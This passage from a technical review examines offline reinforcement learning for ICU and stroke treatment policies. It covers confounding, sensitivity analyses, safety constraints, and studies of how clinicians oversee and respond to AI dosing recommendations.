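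Researchers cannot determine the true Γ from the data. Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible value with the doctors who made the decisions, or reporting the value at which the conclusion changes. If researchers report that a policy outperforms current practice only when Γ is below 1.3, clinicians can question that specific claim. Researchers could also leave out a recorded variable such as lactate and measure how much it changes the odds of treatment. If lactate alone changes those odds threefold, a result that fails at a Γ of 1.3 is fragile.

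### A gain that disappeared in stroke records

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, an August 2026 preprint by Kihun Rhee, describes a policy whose apparent benefit disappeared when the reward changed. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins (or none of them) during acute care and again at discharge.

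The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was the negative of this score divided by 6, with a penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability. Rhee tested five algorithm families and 14 reward designs, though not in every combination. Rhee first screened all five families under one reward and found no evidence of improvement, then used only conservative Q-learning in the main reward experiments.

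Under the standard reward, FQE estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors' by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then residualised the outcome by training a model to predict each patient's disability from baseline information and subtracting the prediction from the outcome. A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 received a positive reward, and one with a predicted 1 and an actual 2 received a negative reward. Residualising both the final outcome and early deterioration reduced the gain to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

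| Final outcome | Early deterioration | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Raw score | Raw penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed | No penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed | Raw penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed | Prognosis removed | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

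The paper attributes 218.6 percent of the estimate's fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 to the change in the final outcome. This percentage is a ratio of two changes, not a share of the bias. It exceeds 100 because changing the final outcome alone pushed the estimate below zero, and residualising the deterioration penalty partly reversed that drop. With one-year outcomes for 35,744 patients, the estimate fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

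All of these gains are tiny. The paper uses one point on the disability scale, equal to 0.167 in reward units, as the smallest clinically important difference. Even the gain of 0.0101 is only about 6 percent of that. The first result also lost statistical significance in a stricter test that treated each of the three random seeds as one observation.

### Whether prognosis in the reward was the cause

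Rhee proposes a mechanism called *reward-embedded confounding*. Severe strokes lead to both more intensive treatment and worse disability. The raw reward reflects both the patient's original prognosis and any effect of treatment, so the algorithm may confuse the two. Riachi and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier sepsis system, whose reward subtracted points for high organ failure scores. Severely ill patients received aggressive treatment and had low rewards, so the algorithm learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for them.

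The mechanism is plausible, but the stroke experiment does not establish it. Let R be the raw reward from the disability score and f(x₀) the predicted disability from baseline information x₀. Residualising adds f(x₀)/6 to every patient's reward. Both policies start with the same patients, so this addition cancels when their true values are compared:

E_RL[R + f(x₀)/6] − E_doctors[R + f(x₀)/6] = E_RL[R] − E_doctors[R]

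Removing baseline prognosis can therefore change an imperfect estimate of a policy's advantage over the doctors, but not the true advantage. In the opening example, an analysis that ignores severity shows an 18-point difference in mortality. Subtracting each group's expected mortality removes this difference, because 34 deaths were expected with the high dose and 16 without it. An analysis that already adjusts for severity shows no difference before or after the subtraction.

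Several other differences between the experiments could explain the fall. The prognosis model used 743 variables, while the policy's state used 421. If some of the variables missing from the state influenced both treatment and outcome, residualising may have removed ordinary confounding that the state did not account for. The residualised reward also dropped the separate penalty for death and the bonus for a good outcome. A new policy was trained for each reward, so the table compares different policies as well as different rewards.

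The prognosis model may also have removed some real benefit. The appendix lists discharge disability and stroke severity among the variables excluded from the policy's state, but not among those excluded from the prognosis model. If the model used them, it subtracted any benefit of acute treatment already visible at discharge. Using statin treatment as the test case, Rhee estimates that residualising absorbs at most 27 percent of a real effect, but this assumes that the variables were measured before treatment. The paper rightly calls residualising a diagnostic stress test and not a causal correction.

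Two other analyses gave some support. In the first, separate models predicted outcomes with and without statins, and residualising reduced the estimated benefit by 75 percent. Among the 9,900 patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, the reduction was 90 percent, though the small remaining effect was statistically significant. This analysis used the same registry and prognosis predictions, so it is not fully independent. The second analysis found no significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments compared. But dual antiplatelet therapy was associated with fewer deaths, so the result does not mean that the drugs had no effect.

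The study provides little evidence about confounding across a sequence of decisions, because 98.3 percent of the state variables barely changed between the two decision points. Apart from the treatments, the only variable that changed much was a 24-hour severity score, which was missing from about 80 percent of records. The hospitals were specialist centres in one country that already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for a policy to improve care. About 4,900 patients had no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average.

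Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company with little obvious reason to want a negative result. However, nobody outside the company has checked the analysis, and the patient data are not public. The study gives good reason to doubt the original gain, but its explanation for why the gain disappeared is much less certain.

### What the E-value measured

The E-value is another form of sensitivity analysis. It gives the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

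E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the opening example, RR is 34/16 = 2.125 and E is about 3.7. Severe illness was four times as common among patients who received the high dose, and it made death four times as likely. Both ratios exceed 3.7, so severity is strong enough to account for the whole difference.

Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 and argues that the result passed a test for hidden confounding while still being wrong. But the calculation did not start from an ordinary risk ratio. It divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential:

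RR = exp(gain / standard error)

Unlike a true risk ratio, this number grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect stays the same, because a more precise estimate has a smaller standard error. The paper calls the conversion "non-standard" and shows how much it depends on the standard error. The E-value rises from 18.37 to 302.43 if all 15 evaluations are treated as independent, instead of only the three random seeds.

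A common approximation for continuous outcomes is RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the effect in standard deviations. The gain corresponds to about 0.06 points of disability and the standard deviation in the cohort was 1.7 points, which gives an RR of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. This ignores the extra terms in the reward, but it suggests that a weak hidden confounder could explain the result. The figure of 18.37 is therefore poor evidence that E-values miss the problem, since a conventional calculation would have shown it.

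### The six-step checklist

Rhee turns the experience into a checklist for studies that claim to improve on doctors' decisions.

| Step | What researchers check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. FQE | Report FQE, and do not rely on values from training alone if they are at least twice as large | Training values were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2. Importance sampling | The effective sample is at least 10 percent of the cohort | 0.21 percent, so the study relied on FQE |
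| 3. Hidden confounding | The E-value is high enough, though this is not sufficient | 18.37 for the larger gain |
| 4. Reward | The gain remains after removing baseline prognosis | It did not remain |
| 5. Other causal methods | Methods outside reinforcement learning agree | Most of the apparent benefit disappeared |
| 6. Subgroups | Differences between groups are stable | A pattern by stroke severity remained, but one by hospital did not |

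The first, fourth and fifth steps are useful, but passing them is not proof. FQE can be far too optimistic, as the insulin simulation showed. The 10 percent threshold in the second step is harder to defend, because precision depends on the number of informative patients. Ten percent of 250 patients is 25, too few to detect most treatment effects, while 5 percent of 44,894 is more than 2,000. The third step needs a conventional risk ratio or a bound based on Γ.

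Rhee presents the checklist as a practical version of seven pitfalls listed in the 2019 guidelines, but those guidelines ask three questions and contain no such list. Rhee's reference list also gives the 2019 article the title of the 2018 paper. The checklist therefore has less support from earlier guidance than Rhee suggests, though these errors do not invalidate its steps. It came from one study, and Rhee says it still needs external validation.

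Three well-known studies checked against the list, including the AI Clinician, did not report FQE and were also missing steps 4 to 6. These omissions are gaps in their evidence, but they do not show that the policies were wrong. The checklist itself does not include asking clinicians what the record leaves out, so a policy could pass all six steps even if doctors had based every decision on something nobody wrote down.

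## Restricting what the system may recommend

A learned policy can undertreat the sickest patients even when the records show how ill they were. Gottesman and colleagues found that their sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many died anyway, but there were almost no untreated patients to compare them with.

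Suppose 60 percent of the patients in one very severe state die despite treatment. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, treatment has a value of −20 there. If the program starts every estimate at zero and no patient in that state went untreated, the estimate for "no treatment" stays at zero, which beats −20. A neural network can make the same mistake by extrapolating from mildly ill patients, who often did well without treatment. The error then spreads to earlier decisions, because Q-learning assumes that the best-looking action will follow:

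y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here y is the target that the model learns to predict, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ in the next state s′. If the model badly overestimates the value of even one action, every sequence of actions that leads to it will also look good.

This is why the advice is to keep to actions that doctors took and to policies close to their practice. But such a policy cannot discover a new treatment. If no doctor in the database started vasopressors before the second litre of fluid, the data cannot show whether an earlier start would help. A policy close to the doctors' practice also repeats any mistake that nearly all of them made.

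### Excluding rare actions

The simplest restriction is a minimum number of past patients:

A(s) = {a : n(s, a) ≥ n_min}

where n(s, a) counts the patients in state s who received action a, and A(s) is the list of permitted actions. The count has to be specific to the state, since, as Zhao notes, even a huge database may hold hardly any examples of an unusual treatment in an unusual kind of patient. It should also count patients and not rows, because one patient can contribute a dozen rows. Researchers need to apply the list during training as well as at the bedside. Otherwise the maximum in the target may include a later treatment that the system will never be allowed to recommend.

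Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, keep the k most common treatments instead. They use a decision tree to sort patients into groups that doctors treated similarly, and define the policy as

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) / Z_k if a is among the k most common actions in state s, and 0 otherwise

where μ is the doctors' estimated policy and Z_k is the total probability of those k actions. If doctors chose four doses 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time, k = 2 keeps the first two and raises their probabilities to 62.5 and 37.5 percent. Another version picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

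In rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis data, these policies had higher estimated values on average than current practice, while the estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning varied widely. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee an improvement. A fixed k can also allow a treatment that only one or two patients received, so it works best when combined with a minimum number of patients per treatment.

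### Penalising unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimated value of those that doctors rarely took. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, apply it to diabetes and sepsis. Leaving out a term that keeps ν from concentrating on a single action, training solves

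min over Q, max over ν of α (E_ν[Q(s, a)] − E_μ[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

The distribution ν seeks out actions with high estimated values. The first part of the formula pushes those values down and pushes up the values of actions that doctors took. The second part fits the observed rewards, and α sets the balance between the two. If the values are kept in a simple table and ν is held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

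Q(s, a) = y − α (ν(a | s) / μ(a | s) − 1)

with y now averaged over the patients who received action a in state s. The penalty therefore grows with the same kind of ratio that makes importance sampling unstable.

Suppose doctors give a standard dose 98 percent of the time, with a value of 60, and a second dose 2 percent of the time, with a value of 70. If ν splits evenly between them and α is 1, the standard dose scores 60.5 and the second dose 46. The algorithm chooses the standard dose, although the second dose had better results. In this formula the penalty depends on the share of decisions, not their number, so it is the same whether the 2 percent represents one decision or 10,000.

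Nambiar and colleagues address this over-caution by resampling, which means repeating records of uncommon actions, removing some records of common ones, or both. If this raises the second dose's share to 20 percent, its score becomes 68.5 and the algorithm selects it. They report that resampling substantially improved expected outcomes over both ordinary conservative Q-learning and standard care. But repeated records add no new patients, so if the value of 70 came from a few patients who survived by chance, resampling brings back the overestimate that the penalty was meant to remove.

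Conservative learning makes a policy less likely to recommend a treatment because it has overestimated the treatment's value. Zhao describes this as evidence about statistical behaviour, "not a certificate of clinical safety".

### Requiring an improvement over current practice

Safe policy improvement starts from a baseline, usually the doctors' own policy, and requires that the new policy is unlikely to be worse:

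P(V(π) ≥ V(μ) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is the accepted chance of error. One approach is to keep the baseline policy unless the lower confidence limit for the new policy's value exceeds the baseline's value. With an effective sample of a few dozen patients, few new policies would pass this test.

Another approach lets the policy depart from the baseline only where there are enough data. Suppose that, of 500 patients in the same clinical state, 300 received dose A, 175 dose B and 25 dose C, and the minimum is 50 patients per dose. The new policy moves 95 percent of the probability to whichever of A and B did better. It keeps C's probability at 5 percent, whereas exclusion would reduce it to zero.

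The guarantee applies to the average across all patients. A policy that raises survival by 2 percentage points in the 90 percent of patients who are mildly ill and lowers it by 10 points in the 10 percent who are severely ill still improves overall survival by 0.8 points. Researchers would need a separate guarantee for the severely ill, based on far fewer patients.

### Limiting harm

A constrained objective separates harm from benefit:

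maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ c̄

V_r is the expected total reward, V_c is the expected total of some harm, and c̄ is the limit on V_c. Unlike a penalty in the reward, the limit applies however large the benefit, but it restricts only the average harm, so the harm to an individual patient can exceed it.

Suppose the harm is the number of hours a patient spends with a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg, and the limit is an average of half an hour. Two policies each treat 1,000 patients:

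| | Hours below 55 mmHg | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.5 for every patient | 0.50 |
| Second policy | 0 for 990 patients, 48 for the other 10 | 0.48 |

The second policy meets the limit by a wider margin, but it leaves ten people in profound shock for two days. If its estimated reward is higher, the algorithm will select it. Zhao warns that limits on expected values may not be enough when a rare violation is severe.

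Researchers can limit the probability of a severe event instead:

P(C > c_max) ≤ β

where C is one patient's total harm. If no more than 1 patient in 1,000 may spend over four hours below 55 mmHg, the second policy fails. The difficulty is checking such a limit from records. If none of n patients has the event, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so demonstrating a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 patients whose treatment matched the policy.

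If a harm cannot be negative, its average is zero only when no patient suffers it, so a limit of zero also prevents a system from meeting the average limit while harming some patients. Nambiar and colleagues suggest a limit of zero for strict safety guidelines. This can work for a prohibited prescription, but not for low blood pressure, because some patients already have it when they arrive.

### Blocking actions and abstaining

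A fixed clinical rule removes an action before the system compares values:

a* = argmax of Q(s, a) over the actions in A(s) that are not in B(s)

where B(s) lists the actions forbidden in that state. The rule works even if the learned values are badly wrong, as long as its inputs are correct. A rule about allergies cannot protect a patient whose allergy nobody recorded. Rules can also prevent undertreatment, because "no fluid and no vasopressor" is one of the 25 actions and a rule can forbid it when blood pressure is dangerously low. Several rules together may forbid everything, in which case the system needs a fallback, such as calling a doctor.

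Abstention deals with cases that nobody wrote a rule for. A simple version recommends an action only if

Δ(s, a) − 1.96 × SE(s, a) > 0

where Δ is the action's estimated advantage over usual treatment and SE is its standard error. An advantage of 6 percentage points in survival with a standard error of 2 passes, because the lower limit is about 2. An advantage of 15 points with a standard error of 10 fails, because the lower limit is about −5. Zhao lists other possible responses to uncertainty, including collecting more information, offering fewer actions and escalating to a human, and says the choice should depend on how easily a mistake can be reversed.

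When the system abstains, the doctor decides as before, so the ratio π/μ is 1 for that step and abstaining does not reduce the effective sample size. But a system that rarely gives advice may have little effect, and it is likely to abstain most often for unusual and very sick patients. Studies should therefore report how often the system abstains at each level of severity.

### Restricting the states a policy leads to

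A series of actions that are each common in the data can still bring a patient to a state the data rarely contains. A moderate fluid dose has many precedents, but giving it at twelve consecutive steps may produce a fluid balance that almost no recorded patient reached. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) restricts the resulting states as well as the actions.

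Their method, OGSRL, includes a classifier that they call a guardian. It estimates how densely the recorded combinations of state and dose surround a proposed one, and marks those in sparse regions as outside the data. The policy then has to satisfy an extra constraint:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≤ c̄_g and V_c(π) ≤ c̄

where g is 1 for a combination outside the data and 0 otherwise. This is another limit on an average, but the harm is now a count of steps. Ignoring discounting, an average of 0.05 such steps per patient means that at most 5 percent of patients ever leave the data, since each of them must contribute at least one step.

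Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with 4-hour steps and continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score. The clinical constraints concerned oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. In the table, agreement is the share of recommendations close to the doctor's dose.

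| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based, clinical constraints only | Almost 0% | Not computable |
| Model-based, clinical constraints and guardian (OGSRL) | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Doctors | – | 6.32% |

OGSRL's estimated mortality was 78 percent below the doctors', and its cumulative reward was 51 percent higher. It also reduced the share of states with low oxygen saturation by 49.8 percent and with low urine output by 19.6 percent. The guardian made the model-based policy more realistic, but adding it to conservative Q-learning raised estimated mortality.

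The mortality figures come from simulated patients. The simulator predicts a patient's next state from what happened to similar past patients, and the model-based policies were trained in the same kind of simulator. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would therefore also score well in the evaluation. An estimate based on importance sampling would be a more independent check.

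A more basic problem is that the state omits blood pressure, even though low blood pressure is the main reason for giving a vasopressor. Its 13 variables include oxygen levels, urine output and age. The guardian would rate a high vasopressor dose as equally well supported for two patients who match on all 13, even if one had a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg and the other 85 mmHg.

The reward is also larger for improvements in patients who are already doing well. An improvement in SOFA score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while an improvement from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. Because the limits on harm apply to the average over all patients, the algorithm can increase its total reward by accepting harm in the patients where this gains the most reward, who may not be the sickest.

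Yan and colleagues also prove that a policy satisfying the constraints will, with high probability, stay within the data for a set number of steps. The required number of recorded combinations is

N > √(ln(1/δ) / (2(α_c − α)))

where δ is the accepted chance that the guardian's boundary is wrong, and α_c and α are two tolerances for points outside it. With δ = 0.05 and a difference of 0.01 between the tolerances, 13 combinations would be enough. It is hard to believe that 13 points could locate a boundary in a space of 13 state variables and two doses. The experiments also replaced the classifier used in the proof with an approximation, so the theorem offers little assurance about the policy in the table.

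### The hazard analysis of the AI Clinician

General limits such as these do not identify which clinical mistakes matter most. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) began by identifying such mistakes. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's creators, used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a safety engineering method that derives requirements for a learned model from the hazards of the whole system. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazards and counted them in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III.

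| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe action | How often doctors took it in that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Too much vasopressor | Pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Too little fluid | Pressure at or below 55, central venous pressure at or below 5 | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
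| Too much fluid | Pressure at or above 75, central venous pressure at or above 15, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL per hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Central venous pressure roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Clinicians disagree about where low and high blood pressure begin, so the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe action significantly less often than doctors for every hazard except too little fluid, where the difference was not significant.

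The team then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the training data had taken one of the unsafe actions. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

| | Unsafe decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −11.9% |

Retraining with a penalty for unsafe actions removed only 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe choices. A fixed rule forbidding the same actions would have removed all of them. The penalty is not a safety limit, because the policy can still choose an unsafe action if the estimated benefit is large enough. This may be desirable if the hazard definitions are imperfect.

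Festor and colleagues conclude that the constraints improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the estimate for the doctors was 0. If rewards still ran from −100 to +100, as in the original AI Clinician, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, far more than in the records. These estimates are poor evidence that the retrained policy performs well.

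The "unsafe" labels are also uncertain. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation, which suggests they tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. The team tried to exclude patients at the end of life but believes some remained. Other patients, such as those with narrowed brain arteries after a haemorrhage, may need unusually high blood pressure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth, so critics can call any definition of "unsafe" subjective. An independent panel of intensive care doctors validated the study's unsafe scenarios.

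The comparison is therefore best understood as a test against four stated rules, and Festor and colleagues did not examine whether breaking them led to worse outcomes. It is still useful because clinicians can read the table and dispute a threshold, which they cannot do with a neural network's penalty. Festor and colleagues also name hazards they did not include, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

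### Why restrictions do not remove confounding

All the restrictions that rely on past records share the records' omissions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a drug that saved lives appeared to raise mortality from 16 to 25 percent, because doctors gave it mainly to severely ill patients and the records did not show severity. A policy of withholding the drug from everyone would meet nearly every requirement in this section:

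- **Support:** 500 patients went without the drug, so withholding it is not a rare action.
- **Conservative Q-learning:** doctors used each option half the time, so the penalty is far too small to change the choice.
- **Safe policy improvement:** the policy's estimated mortality is 16 percent, compared with 20.5 percent under the doctors.
- **Abstention:** the apparent advantage of withholding the drug over giving it is 9 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of about 4, so the system would make the recommendation.

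The true mortality under this policy is 25 percent, so the policy would cause 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients than current practice. A limit on deaths would not prevent this, because the system would check the limit against the same estimate of 16 percent.

A fixed rule could help, because clinicians can base it on trials or physiology instead of these records. A rule against withholding the drug from severely ill patients would lower mortality under the policy to 20 percent, slightly below the rate under current practice. However, someone at the bedside would have to enter whether each patient is severely ill before the system could apply the rule.

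## Clinician oversight of recommendations

A clinician at the bedside may see that a patient is severely ill even if the records do not show it. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to the clinician, who may still miss a bad recommendation. "Human oversight" also covers several jobs.

### What oversight can mean

| Clinicians' role | What they do | What a study should document |
|---|---|---|
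| Defining the problem | Choose the outcome, the patient information and the treatments the system considers | Who chose the objective, whose outcomes count, and which safety rules have no exceptions |
| Reviewing the policy before use | Read its recommendations for many kinds of patient and look for errors | Where it differs from current practice, and what the reviewers rejected |
| Approving each recommendation | Accept, change, delay or ignore it | How the system presented it, how long the clinician took, and what they did instead |
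| Supervising an automatic system | Watch it and stop it if necessary | Who may intervene, and how quickly they can |

Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to judge whether a short-term goal, such as keeping vital signs in range, will lead to better long-term outcomes, and whether each state represents a meaningful group of patients. Reviewers can also change a patient's measurements and see whether the recommendation changes as expected. If the recommendation depends on something clinically irrelevant, the data or the policy probably contains an error.

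Clinician review would catch a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients. It is much less useful for showing that a plausible policy is better than current practice, because the reviewers themselves do not know the right doses.

Zhao says that studies should state whether a system's recommendations will be advisory or autonomous in use, when clinicians can override them, and how the researchers will analyse the overrides. The more immediate and irreversible the action, the stronger the evidence should be. A doctor who approves every dose can object before the patient receives it. But if a pump adjusts the dose every 10 minutes and the doctor visits every 4 hours, the pump makes 24 changes between visits.

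An advisory system can become almost automatic without any change to the software. If staff accept nearly every recommendation within a few seconds, nobody is really checking them. This is one reason to record response times, as Zhao recommends, whatever the legal duties of oversight.

### The joint policy

Clinicians may follow a recommendation only in part, or not at all, so Zhao describes the policy that patients experience as a joint one. It can be written as

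π_joint(a | x) = Σᵣ π(r | s) × h(a | x, r)

where r is the recommendation, s is the state the algorithm uses, and x is everything the clinician knows about the patient. The last term, h, is the probability that the clinician gives treatment a after seeing r. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses a similar model, in which a person's action depends on the options a system offers, the current situation and chance. Most off-policy estimates describe π alone, which matches the joint policy only if clinicians follow every recommendation.

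Suppose 20 percent of recommendations are wrong and clinicians accept 60 percent of those. Then 12 percent of all decisions follow a wrong recommendation, compared with 20 percent if the system acted automatically. But clinicians also reject good advice. If they reject 30 percent of the good recommendations, 100 decisions divide as follows:

| | Wrong recommendation | Good recommendation |
|---|---|---|
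| Clinician accepts | 12 | 56 |
| Clinician rejects | 8 | 24 |

Clinicians use their own judgement in the 32 decisions where they reject the advice. If they choose wrongly in a quarter of these, they make 8 more errors, for a total of 20, the same number the automatic system would make. If they had accepted all the good advice, the total would be 14.

The result depends heavily on why clinicians reject advice. If they usually reject it because they have information the system lacks, their error rate in those 32 decisions might be 10 percent instead of 25 percent, and the total would fall to about 15.

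Errors also add up over a hospital stay. If each decision independently has a 12 percent chance of following a wrong recommendation, 81 percent of patients with 13 decisions will receive at least one wrong treatment this way.

### Offering several treatments

In many states, several treatments have almost the same estimated value, but a system that recommends only the best one does not show this. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *set-valued policy*, which gives the clinician a list of near-equivalent treatments. The clinician or patient can then consider factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects, personal preferences or equipment availability.

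The value of such a policy depends on which treatments the clinician picks. Tang and colleagues assume the worst:

V^π(s) = min over a in π(s) of Q^π(s, a)

Here π(s) is the list offered in state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward if the clinician gives a now and then always picks the worst option on each later list. They require this value to stay within a chosen margin, ζ, of the best achievable value V*:

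V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

A simpler rule would list every treatment whose value is within 5 percent of the best, assuming ideal treatment afterwards, but small losses add up over repeated decisions. If the best policy gives 90 percent survival and the clinician picks an option that is 5 percent worse at each of 13 decisions, survival falls to 0.9 × 0.95¹³, or 46 percent. Tang and colleagues' method accounts for later losses in selecting which treatments to offer now, so survival stays at or above 85.5 percent if the estimated values are correct.

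Such a policy has been proven to exist when patients never return to an earlier state and rewards are never negative. Sepsis patients do return to earlier states, and the usual reward for death is −100. If the best achievable value is −20 and the margin is 5 percent, the threshold is −19, which even the best treatment fails to reach. Scoring death as 0 removes the negative reward, but patients can still return to earlier states.

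Tang and colleagues use a percentage margin because a fixed loss of 5 points matters more to a patient with a 20 percent chance of survival than to one with a 95 percent chance. But a 5 percent margin still allows a loss of almost 5 points for the healthier patient. The list could therefore include a treatment that nearly doubles that patient's risk of death, and few doctors would call such a treatment equivalent to the best one.

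Offering several options also enlarges the effective sample, as Gottesman and colleagues suggested. In the earlier example, if a second option raised agreement with doctors from 70 to 90 percent per decision, about 980 patients would count instead of 37. However, researchers have to assume how doctors will choose from the list, and seeing the list may change their choices.

### How doctors respond to sepsis recommendations

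*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each, on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, a suggestion from the AI Clinician, or that suggestion with a simple explanation of which measurements had influenced it most.

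| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with AI suggestions but not with other doctors' doses. The figures include movement in either direction, so part of each is due to chance. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its suggestions. Suggestions above the usual dose made prescriptions more varied and those below it made them less varied, so a system like this would not necessarily standardise care. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the experiment shows that advice influences doctors but not whether it helps patients.

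Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how clinicians use AI treatment recommendations. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. They chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from what doctors had usually done. Each participant treated the first patient without AI, then saw progressively more information from the AI with each of the other three.

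Participants chose the recommended treatment about 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen it. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, and two followed at least part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, of 12, did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or give fluid first and wait to see whether the patient still needed the vasopressor.

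Some objections arose from how the researchers had framed the problem. One recommended fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Clinicians also disliked committing to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally check its effect after one or two. Eleven of the 24 wanted information that the system did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs, which helps show whether more fluid would be useful. This supports the case for bedside oversight, because clinicians could use such information to correct for some of what the records omit.

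Clinicians' judgement can also block improvements. Eight participants expected the system to follow treatment guidelines, and one rejected an early vasopressor because doctors "never jump straight to vasopressors" before giving fluid. Nobody knows whether that recommendation was right. If clinicians accept only what they would have done anyway, a system can do little harm or good.

### Unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward

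*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a test of whether doctors catch dangerous AI advice. At an Imperial College London simulation centre, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six patients, represented by a mannequin with a bedside monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. The team wrote the AI recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

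Doctors chose doses before and after seeing the recommendation. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. They would have stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 percent if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but this assumes the colleague would have rejected the recommendation.

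How well these rates would protect patients depends on how often the system's recommendations are unsafe. If 20 percent were unsafe, doctors would miss about 3 unsafe recommendations in every 100 and stop 23 safe ones. If 2 percent were unsafe, they would miss about 1 unsafe recommendation in every 300 and stop roughly 17 safe ones for every unsafe one they caught. Doctors who find that most of their interventions were unnecessary may well become less willing to intervene.

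The detection rate would probably be lower in practice. The team acknowledges that extreme doses may have inflated the figure, and the doctors had no time pressure or other patients. Colleagues may also weaken oversight. When the nurse gave a scripted challenge to each doctor's decision about an unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

Clinicians can be far worse at detecting less obvious errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

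### A trial of three kinds of advice

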